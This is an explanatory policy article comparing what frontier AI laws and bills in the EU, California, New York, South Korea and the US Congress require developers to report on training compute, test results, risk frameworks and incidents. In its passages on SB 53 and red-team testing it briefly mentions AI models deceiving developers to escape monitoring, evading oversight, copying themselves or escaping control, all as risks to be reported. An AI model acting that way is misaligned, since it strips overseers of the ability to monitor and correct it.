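# What Frontier AI Developers Should Have to Report: Training Compute, Test Results and Risk Management

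## What a mandatory frontier AI report is

A mandatory frontier AI report is information that a law requires the developer of a highly capable AI model to publish or give to a government body. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, have the resources to build them. Depending on the law, a report may cover how much computation was used to train a model, how the model performed on tests (including tests of whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a network), and how the company manages the risk of a disaster. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws of this kind.

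Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos in April 2026. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, this led a White House that had opposed AI regulation to consider government review of such models before release.

An official who wanted to follow a model like that from the beginning would need more than one document, because most of the answers do not exist when the earliest questions come up. Before training, the official would want to know that a large training run was coming, where it would take place and how the company would guard the resulting model against theft. Once the model existed, the official would want to know what it could do and what the company had done about it. Release might still be months away, but the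 company's staff might already be using the model, so the risks of internal use would matter too. After release, the official would want to hear of any serious incident soon enough to act.

### Trigger, content, recipient and timing

A legislator who wants such reports must decide four things, which debates about reporting often conflate: what triggers a company's duty to report, what the report must contain, who receives it, and when it is due. The recipient may be the public or an agency, and the report may be due at any time from the planning of a training run to the day after an accident.

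The confusion does most harm with training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, because compute can be a trigger for reporting, an item in the report, or both. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) applies to developers of models above 10^26 operations, but the list of things they must publish about a new model doesn't include a compute figure, as the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows. A reader can infer that the model is above the threshold but not by how much. In the EU, compute triggers the heavier duties at 10^25 operations, and the European Parliament and Council's *Annex XI* (2024), a list of required documentation, also includes the number of operations used in training. Someone may therefore think compute is a poor way to decide who reports and still want the figure in the report, or the other way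 round.

A law can also combine triggers. Under SB 53, every developer above the compute threshold must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish summaries of their risk assessments.

How much a company can safely disclose depends on who receives the report. Researchers and customers can scrutinise a public report, but competitors and criminals can read it too. In California, companies publish their risk policies and model reports, and may redact them to protect trade secrets or security if they explain the redactions. They send summaries of risks from internal use confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the EU regulator can request a model's technical documentation, while companies that build products on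 the model receive a separate set.

The timing of a report limits what can trigger it. A duty to report before or during training can depend on compute but not on the model's test results, because the model does not exist yet. Developers have to reserve machines well in advance, so the preamble to the EU's AI Act treats them as able to know before training ends that a model will cross the compute threshold. Under the rule on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, they must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will.

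### Models, training and FLOP

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines an AI model as a large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a certain way, called the architecture. During training, the computer exposes the model to data and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model learns. Laws often call these parameters "weights". Anyone who copies a model's weights has, for most purposes, the model, which is why several reporting rules cover how a company protects them.

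Training has two stages. Pre-training is the first, very large run on broad data, which gives the model most of its general knowledge. Post-training is what the developer does afterwards to shape and improve the model, such as fine-tuning it on selected examples or using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good attempts. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, though post-training could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. They recommended counting only pre-training compute, but SB 53 counts both stages.

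The unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip or computing cluster. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. A single A100 running at that speed for a week (604,800 seconds) performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

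Policy documents sometimes confuse total operations with operations per second. The CSIS comparison spells out "FLOPs" as "floating-point operations per second" in a passage about training thresholds, which are totals. The US executive order of October 2023, published in the Federal Register (2023), used both measures. It required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations in total, and on computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with that maximum would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations, even if it could run at full speed throughout. If the 10^26 threshold were read as a speed, it would describe a machine a million times faster than that cluster.

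One A100 running at full speed would take about a thousand years to perform 10^25 operations and ten thousand years to perform 10^26. Ten thousand A100s would take about a year to perform 10^26, and longer in practice, because real training runs never use a chip's full speed. Newer chips are faster, and developers now use them in very large numbers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the size of training runs, estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4, 3.8 × 10^25 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (405B means 405 billion parameters) and 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3. By mid-2025 it had identified 33 models above 10^25. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, gives a rough figure of 1.3 × 10^27 for the largest models of 2026.

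California's threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the European threshold of 10^25. At the growth rate Heim and Koessler cite, about fourfold a year, the largest training runs take about twenty months to grow tenfold.

Most of these figures are outsiders' estimates. Where a developer has published too little, Epoch AI may infer compute from a model's test scores. When Epoch AI tried this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below California's threshold of 10^26, whereas CSIS, citing Epoch AI's data as of May 2026, counts it among three models above 10^26.

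### Tests and frameworks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Developers routinely publish benchmark scores when they release a model, mostly to show how good it is.

A national-security test has the narrower purpose of finding out whether a model could help with an attack or cause other harm of concern to defence and intelligence agencies. For example, until official testing guidance existed, the 2023 order required companies to report the results of certain "red-team" tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw out dangerous behaviour. These covered whether a model made biological weapons easier for non-state actors to obtain, and whether it could discover and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or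 copy itself. Some national-security tests are benchmarks, while in others experts spend days working with the model. The developer, an outside firm or the government may run them. CSIS reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. A detailed result can itself be sensitive, since an account of exactly where a model helped with a pathogen might help someone else attempting the same work.

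A frontier AI framework is a developer's standing policy on severe risks, whereas test results describe a particular model. SB 53 defines the framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". It has to cover, among other things, what level of ability the company would treat as dangerous, what safeguards it would then apply, and how it secures unreleased weights. Developers also publish a transparency report with each new model, and a large developer's report must summarise the risk assessments made under the framework and their results. If the transparency report is detailed enough, a reader can use the two documents to see how a test came out and what the company had promised to do if it came out badly.

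These laws define "catastrophic risk" narrowly. In California, it means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. The definition doesn't cover harm from a model giving thousands of people bad medical advice.

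### How reporting became law

The idea entered US law through President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It directed the Commerce Department to make companies report planned training runs, the protection of model weights and the results of red-team tests. Its main threshold was 10^26 operations, with a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but CSIS describes 10^26 as still the reference point for most state bills. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, with duties for developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2025 and fines for breaches from 2 August 2026. The Act's compute threshold is only a presumption, and under *Article 51* the European Commission can also designate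 a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact warrant it.

Before California passed SB 53, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended transparency duties on a "trust but verify" basis. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, and Illinois has since enacted one as well. At the federal level, the order that followed the Mythos episode, in June 2026, created only a voluntary scheme for access before release. In late July it was still unclear which models would count as frontier models under that scheme (Hess, *White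 House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, 2026).

### The main views and the facts they depend on

One view is that reports should centre on what models can do. A bill in the US House would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Another view is that reports should centre on how companies manage risk. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) would let developers design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, with government bodies checking the claims. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, object that state proposals such as California's impose complex and costly administrative processes. By contrast, the advocacy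 group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law asks too little because it provides no systematic way to verify compliance. On what should trigger reporting, Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter for selecting models for closer scrutiny, but not as a measure of how dangerous a model is.

The camps disagree about values and about four questions of fact. The first is whether all developers can count compute in the same way. If they can't, a threshold will catch one company and miss another that did the same work. The second is whether compute still tracks capability, which is in doubt. OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, though that comparison covers only the final training run, not the experiments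 that led up to it. The third is whether a test score from one developer means the same as a score from another. If it does, the case for reporting test results is much stronger. The fourth is whether anyone outside a company can check that its account of its risk management is true, and the case for requiring that account depends on the answer.

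## What laws and bills require developers to report

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 created the first US duty to report on frontier models. Any company developing such a model, or intending to, had to report its planned training runs and how it was protecting training from interference; who owned and held the model's weights and how they were protected; and its red-team results and what it had done in response. Anyone who built or acquired a computing cluster above the order's speed threshold had to report its location and total computing power. These reports went only to the government.

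The order let the Commerce Department set the reporting schedule. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, proposed quarterly reporting. Companies would have notified the bureau of any covered training run or cluster they had worked on that quarter or planned for the next six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. President Trump revoked the order before the bureau finalized the rule. Neither California's SB 53 nor the main federal bill of 2026 requires early warning of a planned training run, as the order did.

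### The European Union and South Korea

Article 53 of the EU AI Act sets duties for companies that place general-purpose models on the European market, with some exemptions for open-source models. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. A model that crosses the Act's compute threshold is presumed to have systemic risk, but the company can try to rebut that presumption when it notifies the Commission. The Commission decides case by case whether to designate a model below the threshold, as the think tank Third Way notes. Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission weighs, including the number of parameters, the training data, compute, benchmark results and the model's reach. Reach is presumed to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

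The central EU document is the technical file described in Annex XI. For a general-purpose model, it covers the architecture, training process, data, compute, training time and energy used. For a model with systemic risk, the company must also describe in detail how it evaluated the model, what the results were, and any adversarial testing it did. The file is the only document required by laws now in force that clearly includes both a compute figure and test results.

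The company hands this file over only when the AI Office (the Commission's unit for AI) or a national regulator requests it, so the file can contain a compute figure that no official has read. The largest models are a partial exception, because a company whose model crosses the threshold must send a notice with enough information to show that the model meets the condition. The public gets a summary of the training data, but not the technical file.

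Most of the large developers follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code's model documentation form turns Annex XI of the Act into fields, each marked for the AI Office, national regulators or companies that build on the model. The compute field is for regulators only. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a signatory sends the AI Office its risk framework and, for each model with systemic risk, a report on the model's risks and safeguards. The deadline for a first report on a serious incident depends on the harm. It is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, for example, and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. The EU rules also cover a wider range of risks than the US laws. CSIS points out that they include large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

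The Commission can now enforce these duties by demanding documents, evaluating models itself, and requiring a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can be fined just for giving incorrect or misleading answers to a request for information.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also uses a compute threshold. Its implementing decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and adds other conditions. Companies that meet these conditions must assess and reduce risks over the system's whole life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

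### California's SB 53

SB 53 requires less information than the EU does, but makes more of it public. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists what every frontier developer must publish with a new model: its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A customer could find most of this on an ordinary product page. Large developers must add risk summaries, which are more informative and must also cover the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and any other steps the company took under its framework.

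Neither list includes benchmark scores. A company that tested whether its model could help someone make a pathogen would report the result only if the test was part of a catastrophic-risk assessment, and then only in summary. The legislature's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the reporting requirements don't specify a format, so two companies can comply fully with documents that readers can't compare.

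Most of a company's obligations under SB 53 come from its own framework, which the law requires a large developer to follow. Besides dangerous capabilities and the security of model weights, the framework must cover how the company responds to incidents, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must review the framework every year. It can change the framework, even to lower its own standard, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

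Developers send two kinds of report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and both stay out of public records. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. All frontier developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. From 2027 the Office will publish an annual report on incidents, using anonymised and aggregated information.

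SB 53's definition of an incident leaves out some events that an official would presumably want to hear about. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of an unreleased model and nobody had yet been hurt, this part of the law would not require the developer to report the theft. The definition does cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, even without an injury, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

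The penalty clause also covers fewer developers than the reporting duties do. It applies only to large developers, and it lets the state's Attorney General, and no one else, seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less must publish a transparency report and report incidents, but the clause sets no penalty if it doesn't.

SB 53's definitions may soon change. The California Department of Technology is collecting comments for a yearly review, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. AB 1, the ASSURE Act, introduced on 7 December 2026, would go further. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the bill would lower the compute threshold to 10^25, place outside evaluators inside the companies, strengthen enforcement, and treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as a catastrophic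 risk. Mowshowitz, a blogger who read the bill's text, strongly endorses it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was once stricter than SB 53, but amendments made the two similar. Its threshold is also 10^26 operations (Rijo 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The clearest difference in reporting is that New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. CSIS finds that New York's act, unlike most of the frameworks it compared, has no protections for whistleblowers.

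Legislators in New York and California considered requiring companies to hire outside evaluators. The first version of New York's bill included this requirement, but it met fierce opposition and was not in the text the governor signed. California legislators added it in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Both laws let companies decide whether to use outside evaluators and only require them to disclose whether they did. Illinois's SB 315 does make third-party evaluation mandatory. Michigan's pending bill would also require it, but Massachusetts's would not.

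*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed it on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including the Republican Scott Franklin and the Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill comes from a broader package, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

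The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, keeps California's trigger of 10^26 operations but sorts developers by spending as well as revenue. Over the past 36 months, a "large" developer has spent $1 billion or more on developing AI and earned revenue above $50 million. A "very large" one has spent $10 billion or more and earned revenue above $5 billion. Spending includes training, security and evaluation, and the totals include affiliated companies. A company that spends billions on training and earns $100 million a year would be large under this bill but not under SB 53. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

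The bill would require all frontier developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified model. Of the eleven items it lists, the first seven closely follow California's basic list. The other four cover each catastrophic-risk assessment under the developer's framework, its results, the use of third parties, and other steps under the framework. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes this as a report on the model's "capabilities", among other things, but none of the eleven items is a general account of what the model can do. As in California, the report would include test results only as part of the risk assessments. It would have to be machine-readable, which would make it easier to compare developers.

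The FRONTIER Act would in several places give the federal government more information than SB 53 gives California. A company that redacts a public document under SB 53 must keep the full version for five years. The FRONTIER Act would allow similar redactions, but the company would also have to send the full version to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. A company that released a model confidentially for security reasons, for example to a few organisations that defend networks, could delay the public report but would have to give it to the Under Secretary by the time it released the model to them.

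The FRONTIER Act would also tighten the rules on incidents by removing California's condition that someone must have been hurt. Stolen weights or a loss of control would count as incidents even if nobody was hurt. A developer would have 72 hours to report once it had enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. Developers would report confidentially, although state attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports.

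Under the federal bill, large developers would send the Under Secretary a summary of an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use at least every three months, unless they and the Under Secretary agreed on another reasonable schedule. California's SB 53 lets the developer set the alternative schedule itself and only requires it to tell the state. SB 53 calls for a summary of "any assessment", which a company might read as requiring nothing if it made no assessment that quarter. The federal bill's wording, "an assessment", is harder to read that way.

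Large developers would also have to register with the Under Secretary, naming their significant owners and a contact person, and pay an auditor each year to check whether they had followed their own framework. Very large developers would also have to hire a government-licensed verification organisation to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. This organisation would report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The company would publish redacted copies of the audit and verification reports. For most reporting failures, the bill sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continues. Unlike California's penalties, these would apply to developers of every size.

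If Congress passed the bill, it would probably override much of the state law described above. The Office of Rep. Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of statute the bill's preemption clause targets, and SB 53 itself provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. But the bill is not close to passing. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that in August 2026 Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, and wanted to add language on containing models. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

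A second federal draft bill, tied to Anthropic, was circulating in October. It sets a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, as the EU does, and a revenue threshold of $500 million, as California does. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) dates the bill's last edit to 29 September 2026. The bill would let courts halt a model for 45 days. The FRONTIER Act also includes a 45-day provisional order, but the Secretary of Commerce would issue it.

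### Reports on how compute is divided

None of the laws in force requires a developer to disclose how it divides its computers between training new models, running experiments, serving customers and testing models for safety. California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would require companies to publish monthly reports showing how they split their compute between risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. State Senator Josh Becker introduced the bill on 7 December 2026, with the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, among its sponsors.

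According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill's "frontier visibility reports" would also cover the capabilities of the company's frontier models and the results of staff surveys, including on how much the models speed up the staff's work. The requirement would apply to a developer that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months and had trained at least one model using more than 10^25 operations.

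Unlike the other reports in this section, this one is meant to help the state enforce a cap. From April 2027, the bill would limit the share of compute that a very large developer may use for frontier research and development, though the text leaves the percentage blank. It would also make companies wait before using a new model to speed up their own AI research. The state could not enforce the cap without knowing how a developer divides its compute. That information could be useful even without a cap, since a company that publicly stresses safety would have to show each month how much of its compute goes to safety.

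There is no obvious way to measure the split, however. The bill counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. Suppose a company divides identical chips equally between research and work for customers. Each chip can perform 1,000 trillion operations a second in one number format and 2,000 trillion in a less precise one. If the company counts everything in the first format, research takes half of its compute. If it counts research in the first format and work for customers in the second, the same research takes 1,000 out of 3,000, or a third. Lifland and colleagues warn that a company could choose the method, and the assignment of chips to jobs, that makes its research share look smallest. A company with a wide mix of chips would have the most freedom to do this.

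The scope of the duty also leaves companies ways to avoid reporting some of their research. The $1 billion threshold counts only spending on models above 10^25 operations, so a company might stay below it by doing more of its research with smaller models. A developer could also let a start-up do research with the developer's models, and that compute would not appear in the developer's share.

The cap would begin in April 2027, but Lifland and colleagues find that independent verification of the reports would not become mandatory until October 2028, and that the regulator would have no auditing power of its own in the meantime. They support the bill despite these criticisms, and they advised one of its co-sponsors, the Secure AI Project. They also expect the reports to account for only a small part of the bill's effect, apart from their use in verifying the cap. The legislature had not yet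 considered the bill as of early December.

### The instruments side by side

The table shows what each law requires, or each bill would require, developers to report. New York and Illinois share a column because their laws are similar to California's. South Korea has no column because its law requires developers to report only one item, the results of their risk management.

| Item | 2023 order (revoked) | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act (bill) | California SB 27 (bill) |
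|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Trigger; power of large clusters reported | Trigger, and a figure in the file for regulators | Trigger only | Trigger (10^26 in New York) | Trigger only | Part of the trigger |
| Test results | Red-team results, to government | In the file for regulators | Only in summaries of risk assessments | Through risk assessments | Only through risk assessments | Model capabilities, published |
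| Risk assessment | Response to red-team results | Model report to the AI Office | Summary, published by large developers | Required; outside evaluation mandatory in Illinois | Published, with outside audits for larger developers | SB 53 would still apply |
| Security | Protection of training and weights | In the framework sent to the AI Office | In the published framework | Protection of weights | In the published framework | SB 53 would still apply |
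| Incidents | No | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours in New York | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | SB 53 would still apply |
| Internal use | No | No separate report | Summary to the state every three months | Summary to the state in New York | Summary to Commerce every three months | Staff surveys, published |
| Compute allocation | No | No | No | No | No | Monthly, published |

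The other US texts in the table, like California's and unlike the EU's, don't seem to require developers to report training compute. The FRONTIER Act, like SB 53, leaves the figure out of the transparency report, the framework, the incident reports and the summaries on internal use, and its registration form doesn't include it either. New York and Illinois also seem not to require it, since the obligations CSIS finds in every framework it compared are to have a safety framework, publish it, and assess and mitigate risks.

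In practice, the contrast with the EU is less sharp. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary add items by regulation, such as a compute figure, to one of the reports that very large developers must file. The verification organisations would also have access to a company's records. SB 27's monthly split of compute between uses would not give the total for any one model.

The compute thresholds are harder to maintain because officials get no routine report of how far existing models exceed them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would review the threshold at least every two years and could raise it, but not lower it, taking into account how much more efficient algorithms and chips had become. In judging where California's threshold should be, the state's Department of Technology must consider whether outsiders can verify which models the law covers.

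## Whether compute, spending or capability should decide who reports

SB 53 lists three practical criteria for judging its own definitions. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the state's Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell, before they start training or deploying a model, that the law will apply to them, how complicated it is to work that out, and whether outsiders can verify it.

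A trigger also has to cover the companies whose models could do serious harm, and this often conflicts with the practical criteria. A developer knows early how much compute it will use, but compute is only loosely related to danger. A model's capabilities are more closely related to danger, but nobody can measure them until the model exists.

### The case for training compute

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is linked to risk by a chain of correlations. More training compute lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts data such as the next word of a text. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm because people can misuse them for more purposes and will rely on them more. None of these correlations is perfect, and Heim and Koessler call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk".

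Much of their case is practical. Compute is a single number that a developer can easily calculate from the model's design or from records of chip use. Because the developer knows it roughly before training starts, a government can ask for protection against theft before the model exists. Cloud companies that rent out chips can also check how much computation a customer used without seeing the customer's data or code.

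A compute threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer that uses less compute with the same design and training method gets a weaker model. If the law used a benchmark score instead, the developer might be able to lower the score without making the model much less capable.

Finally, cost rises with compute. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the chips for a final training run would cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26. A high threshold therefore spares most start-ups and universities without a separate exemption. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also stresses this advantage.

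Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should be a first filter but should not decide which safeguards a model needs. They think a crude measure should trigger only light, provisional duties, while a more precise one can justify heavier duties. A developer that crosses a compute threshold should have to notify the government, test the model and assess its risks. The results should then inform the choice of safeguards, and the developer should be able to drop precautions that prove unnecessary. Similarly, the US Environmental Protection Agency makes a thorough ecological risk assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration.

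The most serious objections to using compute as the first filter in a reporting law concern the dangerous models it misses, because nobody examines those further. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer spends some money on tests and reports, but the later stages clear the model.

### Hooker's critique and the veto of SB 1047

Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds will miss many risky models. At the time, she headed Cohere For AI, the research lab of the AI company Cohere, which drew on her essay for a policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*. She calls current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Better data, better training methods and extra computation when answering can all make a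 model more capable with little or no increase in training compute.

Developers can also use distillation, in which they train a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this as a way to get a comparable model with much less compute and perhaps stay below a threshold. That weakens Heim and Koessler's claim that a developer has to give up capability to evade a threshold, because it assumes that the training method stays the same.

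Hooker argues against compute thresholds partly on the grounds that small models now often beat much larger ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with about 4.5% as many parameters. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because training a small model on far more data can use as much compute as training a larger one. But BLOOM is about two years older than Aya 23 8B, so the comparison does support Hooker's point that the level of capability a fixed threshold corresponds to can change quickly.

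Hooker also objects that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. Researchers can predict roughly how loss will fall as compute grows, but they are poor at predicting when a particular dangerous ability will appear, so they can't say where a threshold belongs. The biological model xTrimoPGLM used about six times the compute at which the 2023 US order set its separate threshold for such models, yet Hooker saw no sign that it posed a decidedly different risk from earlier models. A developer could also avoid that threshold by keeping biological data just under half of the training data.

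Another problem is that the thresholds apply to each model separately. A product may pass a user's request through several models, each below the threshold, and do things that none of them could do alone.

Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a relative one. Each year, regulators would examine the top 5 to 10 percent of models on an index that combined compute with other measures, such as tests for biological risk. The EU similarly sets its poverty line at 60% of median income. Regulators would always have some current models to examine, and could predict roughly how many. A serious drawback, by California's criteria, is that a developer couldn't be sure before training whether the law would apply, because that would depend on what other companies released that year.

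Heim and Koessler mention a simpler moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model so far. If the largest models of 2026 used about 1.3 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would now be about 1.3 × 10^26, close to California's. Developers could at least estimate it in advance.

Governor Newsom was also concerned that SB 1047, which he vetoed, would miss dangerous models. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million to train. Newsom (2024) warned in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", and that smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, without considering whether the system was used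 in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but mostly requires disclosure. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and let the Attorney General seek damages if they failed. The change fits Heim and Koessler's view that a crude measure should trigger only light duties. Newsom's objection about small models still applies, however, because SB 53 leaves them out too.

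### The company as the unit

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that laws mainly cover companies rather than models. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. They estimate that between five and ten US companies are at the frontier.

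One of their reasons is that some dangers do not come from any one model. A company might guard a powerful new algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might also have one model that is a skilled autonomous agent but lacks secret information about biological weapons, and a weaker model that has it. The two together could be more dangerous than either alone.

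Another reason is that a law about models has to define what counts as a new one. Developers constantly adjust, combine and add software to their models, and requiring a full report after every small change would make little sense. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company instead report at regular intervals whether it has found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its models. It would also report major decisions between those reports, whether or not it called the result a new model.

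They compare AI developers to banks, which US law often regulates as companies. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a manufacturer usually can't make a drug more dangerous after it has left the factory.

A spending threshold would also cover some models that a compute threshold misses. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. A law based on a developer's research spending would still have covered it, because OpenAI made it.

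They consider two objections. The first is that a company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. They answer that the law already has ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few companies involved, such tricks would be obvious. The FRONTIER Act counts affiliates together in this way, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill. The second objection, which worries them more, is that dangerous capabilities might spread to many companies well behind the frontier. They admit that they have no very good answer to it.

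A spending trigger does well on California's first criterion, since a company knows its own budget. It does less well on the other two than Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. They object that a compute threshold forces legislators to decide whether to count failed training runs and the compute used to produce artificial training data. A spending threshold raises similar questions, such as how to count chips that a company uses for both research and customers, or engineers who divide their time. The answers matter little for a company that spends $10 billion, but they could decide whether the law covers one that spends about $1 billion. Outsiders also usually can't see a private company's research budget.

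Revenue is easier to establish than research spending, especially for listed companies with audited accounts. But it is a poor guide to a company's AI work, because a laboratory with a very capable model and no product may have almost no revenue.

### Capability, users and designation

A trigger based on what a model can do would cover a dangerous model even if it was cheap to train. The EU's definition of systemic risk already refers to capabilities, and the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have CAISI develop a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks. Such a definition could change as the technology changes.

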